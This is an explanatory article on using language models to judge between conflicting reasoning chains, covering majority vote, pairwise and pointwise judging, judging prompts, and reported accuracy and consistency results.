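# Using a language model to judge between conflicting chains of reasoning, and how far its verdicts can be trusted

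## Why reasoning chains conflict, and what a judge is asked to settle

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually solves a mathematics or science problem by writing out its working and then stating an answer. If it attempts the same problem several times, or if several models attempt it, the workings often differ and can end in different answers. One way to decide which answer to believe is to give the conflicting workings to a language model, sometimes the one that wrote them, and ask it which to trust. Researchers call the general practice of using language models to assess text "LLM-as-a-judge".

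### Chains, and why they differ

*Aggregation of Reasoning* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines a reasoning chain as the written working together with the answer it leads to. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) popularized the idea. It put eight worked examples into the prompt, the text a model receives before it writes. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the example shows that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11 before giving the answer. With such examples, the largest models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Current "reasoning models" write chains without any examples, often very long ones.

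Here is a problem that people, like models, get wrong. A car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and returns over the same road at 60 km/h. What is its average speed for the round trip? Chain A averages the two speeds and gets 45 km/h. Chain B adds the two hours out to the one hour back, divides 120 km by 3 hours and gets 40 km/h. Chain B is right because the car spends twice as long at the lower speed, so a plain average gives the faster leg too much weight. The chains conflict because they give different answers to the same problem. The model that wrote a chain is called its solver.

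A chain of reasoning can reach the correct answer through faulty steps. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains in which LaMDA, a Google model, had reached the correct answer, and found that two had done so by coincidence. Experiments on judges commonly label a chain correct whenever its final answer is correct, so a few faulty chains are labelled correct in the data.

The conflicts arise because models generate text partly at random. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. In the car problem, a solver might start with the average of the two speeds on one run and the time taken by the outward leg on the next. Each token depends on the ones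 before it, so one early draw can decide which chain the model produces.

Some variation remains even when the temperature is set to zero, so that the software always takes the likeliest token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces it mainly to server load. A busy server processes more requests together, and the size of that batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives a slightly different sum. Many reasoning models also don't let users control the temperature. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's interface rejects a direct request that sets the temperature of a reasoning model, while DeepSeek's accepts the setting and ignores it. The same prompt, sent twice to DeepSeek's R1 at a nominal temperature of zero, produced reasoning that differed in length by about 13%.

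### Majority vote

The simplest way to settle a conflict is to ignore the reasoning and choose the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed this method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* and called it self-consistency. Most people now call it majority vote (though a plurality is enough to win). They sampled 40 chains per problem and used a small parser to extract each final answer, which for arithmetic was the first number after "The answer is". On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the chain, adjusted for length, didn't help. It gave 74.1%, because the model assigned about the same probability to correct and incorrect chains.

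Majority voting works because correct chains tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a vote can succeed even when each chain is right only 30% of the time. If the other 70% is spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each gets 7%, and with enough chains the correct answer wins easily. Voting only requires the correct answer to be more likely than any other, which is a weaker condition than being right more than half the time.

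It is still a substantial requirement, and the car problem shows how it can go unmet. Wrong chains there tend to agree on 45, because the natural mistake is to average the speeds. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) explains this using the Condorcet jury theorem, under which a large enough jury is almost surely right if each member is right more often than not and the jurors err independently. Chains from one model share its training and therefore its habitual mistakes, so their errors aren't independent.

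### Where counting fails

If a model's most likely answer is wrong, voting over more chains makes the wrong result more certain. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Compared with a single chain, a vote over 64 chains lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for another. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for the first model and from 27% to 31% for the second, because the vote helped a lot on a minority of questions. Both models are small and do no extended reasoning, and the test is very hard for them, so these percentages are weak evidence about stronger systems.

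The better evidence on reasoning models comes from *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), which tested the same two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on a mathematics set called MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it used to be. But the models were also wrong less often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the chains were right fell from about 37% to 14% on average. A judge working with such models should expect fewer hard conflicts, but more agreement among the wrong chains in those that remain.

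In a minority-correct case, the most common answer is wrong and a less common one is right. Yin and colleagues give an example in which five chains about the interest on a loan of 5,000 rupees answer 10%, 12%, 6%, 6% and 8%. The vote picks 6%, but the correct answer is 12%. The margin can be small even with many samples. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) shows 99 answers to a question about who wrote the novel *Intensity*, of which 47 name Stephen King and 42 name the actual author, Dean Koontz. Majority vote gets every minority-correct case wrong by definition, but *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that methods that read the chains can get many of them right.

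*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports results for 16 chains drawn from each of three open reasoning models on 150 recent contest problems. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 chains reached the correct answer 87.7% of the time. Any method that only picks among existing answers could therefore gain at most 9.3 percentage points over the vote. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was present in 43% of cases (confidence interval 32% to 56%). Yin and colleagues had found it present in more than 80% of failed votes, but they used an older model and mostly multiple-choice questions. Chains often reach the right option by luck when there are only a few to choose from, so the newer, lower figure is probably the better guide to open-ended mathematics.

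Attempts to improve voting without reading the chains have had mixed results. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by signs of the model's confidence, across eight models and five benchmarks, and none reliably beat the plain vote. Marina and colleagues improved results on factual questions by training a small ranker on features such as how close an answer is in meaning to the others, but on MATH-500 it did only about as well as existing methods.

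Counting also fails when answers can't be matched as strings of characters. Wang and colleagues warned that their method needs a fixed set of possible answers. One of the 99 answers about *Intensity* is "steven king", which a string comparison counts as a separate candidate. A better parser could fix that, but longer answers are harder to match. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) observes that equivalent responses can differ in wording and structure. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) gives an example where the answer is a list of entities and no two responses gave the same list. It proposes having a language model read the responses and choose the most consistent one. The model's task is then to pick the typical response, which need not be the correct one.

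A question can also have several correct answers. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) studies questions about cause and effect, such as which set of variables a researcher should control for, where several sets may do equally well. In its worked example, 60% of a model's answers are valid but split evenly among four sets, while the remaining 40% all name one invalid set. Each valid set gets 15% of the vote, so the invalid one wins, even though an answer picked at random would be valid 60% of the time. In the paper's data, an invalid answer got the most votes in 226 (39%) of the 576 pools of sampled answers that contained at least one valid answer.

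### What a judge can win

A judge is a language model that reads chains and returns a verdict on them. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, classifies judging by how many candidates the model receives at once. In pointwise judging it receives one chain and scores, accepts or rejects it; a judge that accepts or rejects single chains is also called a verifier. In pairwise judging it receives two chains and picks the one that is right, or the better one. A pointwise judge given only chain A has to detect unaided that averaging the speeds is a mistake. A pairwise judge given A and B at least has evidence that 45 is in dispute, but many pairwise prompts force a choice even when both chains are wrong. Developers use such verdicts to choose the answer a system returns, to grade models and to supply rewards during training. For the first use, judging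 is normally reference-free, meaning the judge has no known correct answer or model solution to compare with.

Given two chains, both can be right, both can be wrong, or exactly one can be right. The judge's choice affects whether the final answer is correct only in the third case, the mixed pairs, because in the other two both options are equally right or wrong. For example, if chain A is paired with a chain that leaves out the outward leg and answers 60 km/h, the judge can't get the correct answer of 40 km/h by choosing either one.

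Suppose that, across many problems, both chains are right in 50% of pairs, both are wrong in 20%, and exactly one is right in 30%. The entries below are percentages of all pairs.

| Case | Share of pairs | Correct with a random pick | Correct with a judge right on 80% of mixed pairs | Correct with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
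| Exactly one right | 30 | 15 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 74 | 80 |

A perfect judge would score 15 points more than a coin toss, and a judge that is right on 80% of the mixed pairs scores 9 points more. A judge that is right on fewer than half the mixed pairs does worse than a coin toss. A coin toss is not always the right comparison, though. If the first solver is correct in 25 of the 30 mixed pairs, always trusting that solver scores 75%, so a judge that scores 74% adds nothing.

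The same arithmetic explains why reported accuracies for judges are hard to compare. On problems with a single right answer, two right chains always agree, so a system that consults its judge only when chains conflict never sends it these pairs, where either choice would be correct. It does send pairs with two different wrong answers. If half of the both-wrong pairs are like this, the judge sees 40 pairs in every 100, and only 30 of those, the mixed pairs, contain a correct answer. The judge from the table picks a correct answer in 24 of the 40. Its accuracy is therefore 60% on conflicts, 74% on all pairs and 80% on mixed pairs. The gap can be far wider on hard problems. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the source of this decomposition, reports a judge that scored 25% on conflicting pairs and 80% on mixed ones.

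### Measuring verdicts on single chains

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a verifier tends to reject correct chains or accept incorrect ones, so researchers report two rates. The true acceptance rate is the share of correct chains it accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect chains it accepts. Neither means much alone, because both are 100% for a verifier that accepts every chain.

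How far a verifier's acceptance can be trusted also depends on how often the solver is right. If 60 of 100 chains are correct, a verifier that accepts 90% of correct chains and 30% of incorrect ones will accept 54 correct chains and 12 incorrect ones, so 82% of the chains it accepts are correct. On a harder set where only 20 of 100 chains are correct, the same verifier will accept 18 correct chains and 24 incorrect ones, so only 43% of the chains it accepts are correct.

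Other studies compare a judge with a human grader, or with a second judge, and ask how often the two agree. Raw agreement flatters both when most chains deserve the same verdict. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater accepts. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means only the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less than that.

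Suppose a human grader and a verifier each grade the same 100 chains and accept 80. They both accept 70 and both reject 10, so their observed agreement, p_o, is 0.80. By chance they would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of chains and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so their expected agreement, p_e, is 0.68. Kappa is then 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. A verifier that accepted all 100 chains would also agree with the grader on 80 of them, but its kappa would be zero.

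## How the judge is prompted

A judging prompt contains the problem and the chains, states what the model must decide, and specifies a verdict format that software can read. Here is a complete pairwise prompt for the car problem, without a reference answer.

```
Below are a problem and two attempts to solve it.
The attempts end in different answers.

PROBLEM
A car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and returns over the same
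road at 60 km/h. What is its average speed for the round trip?

ATTEMPT A
The speeds are 30 km/h and 60 km/h, so the average is
(30 + 60) / 2 = 45. Final answer: 45 km/h

ATTEMPT B
The trip out takes 60 / 30 = 2 hours and the trip back takes
60 / 60 = 1 hour. That is 120 km in 3 hours, and
120 / 3 = 40. Final answer: 40 km/h

Decide which attempt reaches the correct final answer.
Ignore length, style and tone.

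Check the steps of both attempts. Write out your checking
before you decide.

Possible verdicts: A, B, NEITHER (both answers are wrong),
CANNOT TELL.

End with one line: the word "Verdict", a colon, your choice.
```

The opening lines state that at least one attempt is wrong. The prompt must include the full problem because a chain can be free of errors and still answer a different question. The labels A and B keep the solvers' names out of the prompt, since a famous name could sway the judge. The criterion limits the decision to correctness. The prompt asks the judge to write out its checks before giving a verdict because an explanation written afterwards can't change the verdict. Two of the listed verdicts allow the judge not to pick a chain, and the fixed last line lets a program find the verdict without interpreting the rest.

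### One chain, two chains or all of them

*Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* (2025) gives a typical example of a pointwise prompt. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, received a probability problem, the correct solution and a solution described as a student's, and had to return a score from 0 to 100 for correctness and completeness. The researchers asked three times and averaged the scores. The three scores differed little, which they took as a sign of reliability, but it only shows that the judge repeats itself. A judge that makes the same mistake three times also gives three similar scores. (They compared the scores with human ones too, which is a better test.)

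Separate scores are hard to compare. Suppose a judge gives chain A a 7 in one call and chain B a 6 in another. Choosing A assumes that a 7 meant the same thing both times, and nothing in either prompt ensures that. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, explain the difficulty through models of choice such as Bradley–Terry, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. It assigns each item i a hidden quality u_i and sets

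P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_i − u_j))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two qualities. Adding 3 to both leaves the probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine what a score of 7 means by itself. This argument is weaker for correctness than for general quality, which has no natural zero, because a final answer is either right or wrong. A judge could in principle report the probability that the answer is right, which would mean the same thing in every call, but we would have to measure how close judges come to doing this.

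Singh and colleagues had models rate solutions from 1 to 10, either one at a time or in pairs. Rating in pairs led to better choices on programming and contest mathematics problems, though the paired method also used a tournament to decide which pairs to compare.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares ways of prompting a judge on RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response. On the reasoning questions, GPT-4o was right 79.5% of the time when it scored each response separately from 1 to 9, and 91.4% of the time when it named the better of the two. Ties explain a good part of this gap. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-4o gave both responses the same score in about a sixth of the pairs, and a tie earned only half a point. The probabilities a judge assigns to the possible scores often contain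 finer information than the single score it writes. When the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by these probabilities, a response split between 8 and 9 could beat a clear 8. This raised accuracy on the reasoning questions to 87.0% for separate scoring and 93.0% for direct choice, which halved the gap.

Smaller models often did better with separate scores over all of RewardBench, perhaps because comparing two texts is harder. On the reasoning questions, however, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, did best when it scored both responses in one prompt. It reached 87.6% that way, against 81.9% with separate scores. Both results used averaged scores and no written explanation.

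The same judge can also reach opposite conclusions when it scores two answers separately and when it compares them directly. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen judges on SAGE, a set of 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is closer to the task of choosing among one solver's chains. The study measured how often the answer with the higher separate score also won the direct comparison. On mathematics, the most consistent judge's verdicts agreed in this way for 74% of pairs in the easy version and 54% in the hard one. Some of the disagreements are probably harmless, because several answers from one model to the same question may be equally good.

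For a conflict between two chains, the evidence favours a pairwise prompt, at least with a capable judge. The number of pairwise calls grows quickly with more chains. Sixteen chains need 16 pointwise calls but 120 pairwise calls, or 240 if each pair is judged in both orders.

A listwise prompt avoids this by showing all the chains at once. The prompt in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* asks for the most consistent response, and it matched majority voting on mathematics. The results were less favourable in a later test by Oh and Lee (2026), reported in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*. They drew ten responses per question from three models, and each model then judged its own responses. The first two columns of figures give average accuracy on six short-answer benchmarks. The last two cover only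 MATH, a set of competition problems, and give the share of questions on which the selected response had the most common answer.

| Model | Majority vote, accuracy (%) | Listwise prompt, accuracy (%) | Listwise prompt picks most common answer (%) | Random pick has most common answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2 | 67.7 | 72.2 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1 | 75.4 | 89.4 | 84.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 | 82.5 | 91.1 | 83.7 |

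The models were not much better than chance at finding the most common answer, which a few lines of code can do perfectly. The extra prompt also added between 7% and 18% to the running time. Oh and Lee observe that when the model misses the majority answer, it has sometimes reasoned its way to a better one. This is a reason to ask the model which chain is correct, which the universal self-consistency prompt doesn't do. Where answers can be matched, counting them by program is faster and at least as accurate.

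### The criteria

Many judging prompts come from chatbot evaluation and cover much more than correctness. The main prompt in SAGE lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. A wrong chain can do well on most of these, so a prompt for settling conflicts should leave those criteria out.

The prompt also needs to define "correct", because a chain's answer can be right when its working is wrong. *The Weakest Link* (Zimmer, Ji et al., 2026) includes a chain that computes 4.76% and then rounds it to 5%, which is the right answer. A judge should accept this chain if it is assessing the answer, but reject it if it is assessing the working. The car prompt asks about the final answer because the purpose is to decide which answer to return. Someone grading homework, or selecting chains to train another model on, would want the working checked too.

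Beyond that, the exact wording seems to matter little. Feng and colleagues tried two rewordings of their prompt on one small judge, Qwen3-4B, and its consistency hardly changed. Longer instructions do help in some subjects. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gave a small judge a rubric, a structured list of criteria. Its accuracy rose from 84.2% to 95.3% on RewardBench's safety questions, but only from 77.1% to 78.5% on the reasoning questions. A rubric can state the policy that a safety verdict depends on, but not whether a particular algebraic step is valid.

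A rubric may still make verdicts steadier. SAGE measures steadiness in two ways. The first is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order of the answers is swapped. In the hard version, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a flip rate of 25%, even though the prompt warned against being influenced by order. When different people saw the two orders, they disagreed on 33% of pairs. The second measure counts how many verdicts would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits all three verdicts.

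When the judge wrote one rubric for each question and applied it to every pair of answers, the flip rate fell by 16.1% and the contradictions by 11.0%. Feng and colleagues conclude that judges without a fixed rubric apply different standards to different pairs, which they call situational preference. Both figures are averages over several subjects. The gain is probably smaller for questions with one right answer, since the judge's standard can vary less.

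### Reasoning before the verdict

The largest effect in these studies comes from letting the judge reason before it decides. Jayarao and colleagues tested three small Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode on and off. When it is on, the model writes a long chain of reasoning before its verdict. They kept the prompt otherwise identical and showed each pair in both orders. The table gives results for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, on RewardBench's reasoning questions. Computation is relative to an immediate verdict.

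| Method | Accuracy (%) | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | 77.1 | 1.0 |
| Several immediate verdicts combined | 77.8 | 3.0 |
| With a rubric | 78.5 | 1.3 |
| With seven worked examples | 79.2 | 8.7 |
| With a reference answer from a stronger model | 85.7 | 1.6 |
| With thinking | 96.1 | 2.5 |

Thinking before giving a verdict removed more than four-fifths of the judge's errors. The judge was right only with thinking on 16.6% of the items, and right only without it on 1.7%. Combining several immediate verdicts took more compute and barely improved accuracy, which suggests that the errors were systematic. Thinking helped the 1.7-billion-parameter model about as much, raising its accuracy from 65.8% to 86.9%. The highest scores are close to the benchmark's maximum, so they are a poor guide to how often such a judge would be right on hard conflicts.

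In SAGE, Feng and colleagues reran the thirteen judges with a prompt that allowed only a verdict, without an explanation. The flip rate rose for twelve of the thirteen on the easy mathematics pairs. On the hard pairs it fell for nine, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 19.3% to 13.3%. For Qwen3-30B, a weaker judge, it rose from 33.7% to 63.7%.

But SAGE measures consistency, not correctness. Its prompt allows ties, so a judge that called every pair a tie would never change its verdict, while one that reads two nearly equal answers closely may notice a different flaw each time and change its verdict. Some of the judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, also reason internally before writing, so for them the shorter prompt removed only the visible explanation. Feng and colleagues found that the more consistent judges made fewer errors on questions with known answers (a rank correlation of 0.89), so consistency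 is useful for comparing judges. It is much weaker evidence about whether a particular judge should explain its verdicts.

A better-supported exception applies to scores. In their work on score distributions, Wang and colleagues took the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, and found that immediate scores were more accurate than scores given after a brief explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. Once a judge has written an explanation, it puts nearly all its probability on the one score that fits, which removes most of the information about how unsure it was. When GPT-4o scored single responses on RewardBench, the standard deviation of its score distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one.

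That didn't carry over to small judges that had to name the better of two responses. Without an explanation, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the reasoning questions fell from 75.6% to 55.8%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. All these models are older and wrote a short explanation on request. The Qwen3 results, which favour reasoning first, are the better guide for a current model trained to reason at length.

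### Solving the problem first

A judge can write a long explanation and still follow the chain it is supposed to check. For example, it may accept an answer after confirming that (30 + 60) / 2 equals 45, without checking whether that is the right way to calculate the average. Asking it to work the problem out again doesn't reliably prevent this. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) gave a judge wrong answers to GSM8K problems. The judge accepted 71.9% of them when told to recompute the solution with the proposed answer in view. It accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one and could accept only a match. The answers came in a format that suppressed reasoning, so the judge had little working to check. It might have done better on full chains, but the difference between the two procedures is very large.

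Zhou also derives a limit on how often the second procedure can fail. Let s be the judge's accuracy on the problems where the proposed answer is wrong. If the judge reaches its own answer independently, it can accept a wrong one only by producing the same wrong answer. It can't do that more often than it makes mistakes, so

false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − s

The judge in this experiment erred on about 7% of such problems, so its false acceptance rate could be at most about that high. The measured rate was lower because, when the judge was wrong, it usually made a different mistake from the chain's. On the car problem, it might well make the same mistake. This limit applies only to false acceptances. When the judge's own answer is wrong, it rejects every correct chain, so its true acceptance rate can't exceed its accuracy on the problems where the chain is right.

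A judge that averages the two speeds will commit to 45, so it will accept chain A and reject chain B, even though reading B's working first might have corrected its mistake. Committing first in effect makes the judge another solver, but one whose answer decides the outcome. There is little reason to let its answer decide if it is no better at the problem than the model that wrote the chains.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) reports both outcomes in experiments where Claude Opus 4.8 judged short Python programs. In each run, a search generated 96 programs over twelve rounds and started each new round from the best-scoring ones, which pushes the search towards whatever errors the judge misses. Hidden tests then showed which programs really worked.

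In one task, the program had to merge overlapping or touching intervals. With an ordinary prompt, 90 of the 96 programs in the first run and 93 in the second were faulty but scored well. They merged the intervals 1–2 and 3–4, which don't touch. The judge found the responsible line, described what it did and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. When the judge had to write its own solution first, no faulty program scored well in either run. In another task, reading durations such as "2h30m" from text, writing a solution first raised the number of faulty programs with good scores from 37 to 50 in the first run and from 41 to 75 in the second. The judge's own solution accepted malformed input, so programs with the same flaw matched it.

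Gozel suggests a check that takes little effort: have the judge solve the problems beforehand, and mark its solutions with tests it never sees. Claude Opus 4.8 failed the duration task in all three attempts, so the check would have exposed its weakness there. But it solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so its correct committed solution there may have been partly luck. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task every time and was barely fooled even with the ordinary prompt. This suggests testing a judge on the type of problem in question before relying on its general reputation. The study had only four tasks, and two of them showed no effect.

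Developers have hardly adopted the method. Gozel examined 24 judge prompts from eight popular evaluation packages. None has the judge commit to an answer and then reaches a verdict by matching the candidate against it. Nine have the judge reason step by step with the candidate already in view, as in Zhou's less effective procedure. All nine contain the same copied typing error, which shows that they descend from one prompt.

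Other prompts have the judge write its own answer, which informs the verdict but doesn't decide it. In the prompt used by Arena-Hard-Auto, an automated ranking of chatbots, the judge writes its answer before assessing two responses. Both responses are already in the prompt when it does so, and its verdict is an overall preference that also takes concision and creativity into account.

Thirteen of the 24 prompts supply a reference answer. Checking whether a chain agrees with an answer assumed to be correct is easier than working out whether the chain is right. In the Qwen3 experiment above, adding a reference raised accuracy from 77.1% to 85.7%. That reference came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the judge was relying on a stronger solver's work. A reference helps only if the judge can use it. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 51.5% without the reference and 50.1% with it.

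If a trusted reference answer were available, a program could settle most conflicts by comparing the final answers with it. A judge would still be useful when the answers are hard to match or the reasoning itself needs a grade. But a judge settling a real conflict normally has no reference, and accuracy measured with one is weak evidence of how accurate the judge will be without it.

### The permitted verdicts

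Some prompts force the judge to choose. Feng and colleagues reproduce one that asks for the best of four responses and ends with an instruction to choose only one. Their own prompt allows a tie. Neither prompt works very well for conflicting chains. On a problem with one right answer, a tie between two such chains means either that both are wrong or that the judge couldn't determine which, if either, is right. In the first case, the system should draw more chains or use a stronger solver. In the second, it can fall back on the majority vote.

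The invented figures from the previous section can illustrate the effect of letting the judge answer "neither". Out of 100 pairs of chains, 40 were in conflict, of which 30 contained one correct answer and 10 contained none. A judge that had to choose was right in 24 of the 40, or 60%. Suppose it may now answer "neither", and does so for 6 of the 10 pairs with no correct answer and, by mistake, for 3 of the other 30, including 2 that it would have got right. It then chooses an answer in 31 conflicts and is right in 22 of them, or 71%. It has lost two correct answers but flagged six conflicts in which any choice would have been wrong. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and on what happens to the flagged cases.

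It is much less clear how well judges use a "neither" option. RewardBench labels one response in every pair as better, so "neither" is never the right verdict, and SAGE has no correct verdicts to compare with. A judge may choose "neither" too rarely, because it tends to accept whatever it reads, or too often, because it avoids hard cases. Anyone adding the option to a prompt should test it on pairs where both chains are known to be wrong.

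Two of the formats above provide a similar signal without a separate option. A judge that scores both chains in one prompt, as in the work of Singh and colleagues, can give both a low score. A judge that solves the problem first may reach an answer that matches neither chain. If it gets 50 km/h for the car, the mismatch at least shows that something needs rechecking, though in this case the judge would be wrong.

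The format of the verdict matters mainly for small models. Jayarao and colleagues asked for a letter in double square brackets and counted the replies that didn't contain it. On the reasoning questions, the 4-billion-parameter model omitted it in 0.7% of cases when asked for an immediate verdict and in 3.4% when given a rubric. The smallest model omitted it in 7.5% and 16.4%. A longer prompt may make a model more likely to miss the formatting instruction. A system needs a rule for these replies, such as asking again or treating them as "cannot tell", because counting them as votes for A would create a bias unrelated to the model's judgment.

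### Judges trained for the task

The judges so far are general models that receive instructions, but developers can also train a model on examples of verdicts, usually pairs of responses with the better one labelled. Feng and colleagues compared six such judges, all small, with the models they were built from. On hard mathematics pairs, all six had a lower flip rate than their base model, though for one the difference was negligible. Skywork-Critic, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 37.1%, compared with 65.3% for its base model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large general model given only a prompt, was still steadier, flipping on 19.3% of the same pairs.

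A judge can give steadier verdicts without being more accurate. Wang and colleagues compared Prometheus 2, a judge built on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with an ordinary Mistral model of the same size. With the best setting for each, the trained judge scored higher on RewardBench as a whole (75.2% to 72.1%) but lower on the reasoning questions (77.6% to 80.2%). Training a model on examples of what people prefer doesn't necessarily teach it to find mathematical mistakes.

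Bad training examples can also teach a judge to reward length. Feng and colleagues found one in JudgeLM-100K, the training data behind two of the six judges. The question is whether eating too many eggs can cause diarrhea. The answer "no" has a score of 2, while a long string of mostly unrelated questions, on topics such as barking dogs and mattresses, has a score of 4.

Training the judge on correctness is a more promising approach for reasoning. Singh and colleagues trained a single model both to solve problems and to compare pairs of its own solutions, in domains where a program can check the result. Because the pairs come from the current version of the model, the judge trains on the kinds of mistakes the solver still makes. When the trained model chose among its own solutions, it did 7 to 9% better than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning or trained jointly to solve problems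 and judge solutions one at a time.

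## Finding the step where the chains part

Comparing two conflicting chains can narrow a judge's search for a mistake, which would otherwise cover every step. If a problem has one correct answer and two chains give different answers, at least one chain contains an error. If their opening steps agree and are correct, the error must be at or after the first step where the chains differ.

*Beyond Answer Voting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K. Thirty bees leave, 15 return, and another 60 leave. How many come back when all the bees still outside return? One chain computes 30 + 60 = 90, and another correctly computes (30 − 15) + 60 = 75. The chains differ only in whether they subtract the 15 bees that have already returned, so a judge can concentrate on that step.

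In the car problem, chain A starts with (30 + 60) / 2 = 45 and chain B with 60 / 30 = 2 hours. Both calculations are correct and they don't contradict each other, so a judge needs to find a claim on which the chains disagree to expose chain A's mistake. At chain A's average of 45 km/h, the 120 km trip would take 2 hours 40 minutes, but chain B gives 3 hours. The two legs take 2 hours and 1 hour, so chain A is wrong.

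### Comparing and rewriting chains

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) included such comparisons in a larger procedure. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 chains for each problem, checked the more promising ones 50 times each, and returned the chain with the best average score. If the three best chains had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

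In each comparison, the model read both chains line by line, listed their disagreements, traced each one to its earliest source, and only then decided which chain was right. For chains that used different methods, the prompt included an instruction to look for intermediate claims that contradict each other, like the two travel times above. The table shows the number of problems solved.

| Benchmark | Problems | Majority vote | Separate checks | Checks and comparisons |
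|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 75 | 94 | 97 |
| AIME 2024 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

On MATH, checking each chain separately did slightly worse than majority vote because the judge was too lenient. The three best chains had an average score of nearly 90%, so the scores barely distinguished them. Adding comparisons between chains then raised the number of correct answers by ten. But each figure comes from a single run, and the comparisons also added hundreds of model calls and switched from pointwise to pairwise judging, which often helps by itself. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from tracing disagreements to their source.

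Before checking a chain, the model also rewrote it as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs. It had to state each lemma's assumptions in the lemma itself. In the car problem, this might reveal chain A's hidden assumption that the car spends equal time at each speed.

Zhao and colleagues found that rewriting raised the true acceptance rate on 1,080 MATH chains from 84% to 86% and lowered the false acceptance rate from 18% to 17%. The changes were larger on 120 AIME chains, where the rates went from 89% to 93% and from 12% to 7%, but those chains covered only six problems. Rewriting doesn't suit every task. Some olympiad questions ask for a list of numbers that match formulas to gaps in a proof, which is hard to state as a theorem. The full procedure scored 22.7% on these questions, against 25.0% for majority vote.

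Another variant checked pieces of each chain in separate conversations. On MATH, it accepted only 81% of correct chains and still accepted 23% of incorrect ones. Any method that shows the judge only part of a chain risks similar errors, because a step can be hard to assess without its context.

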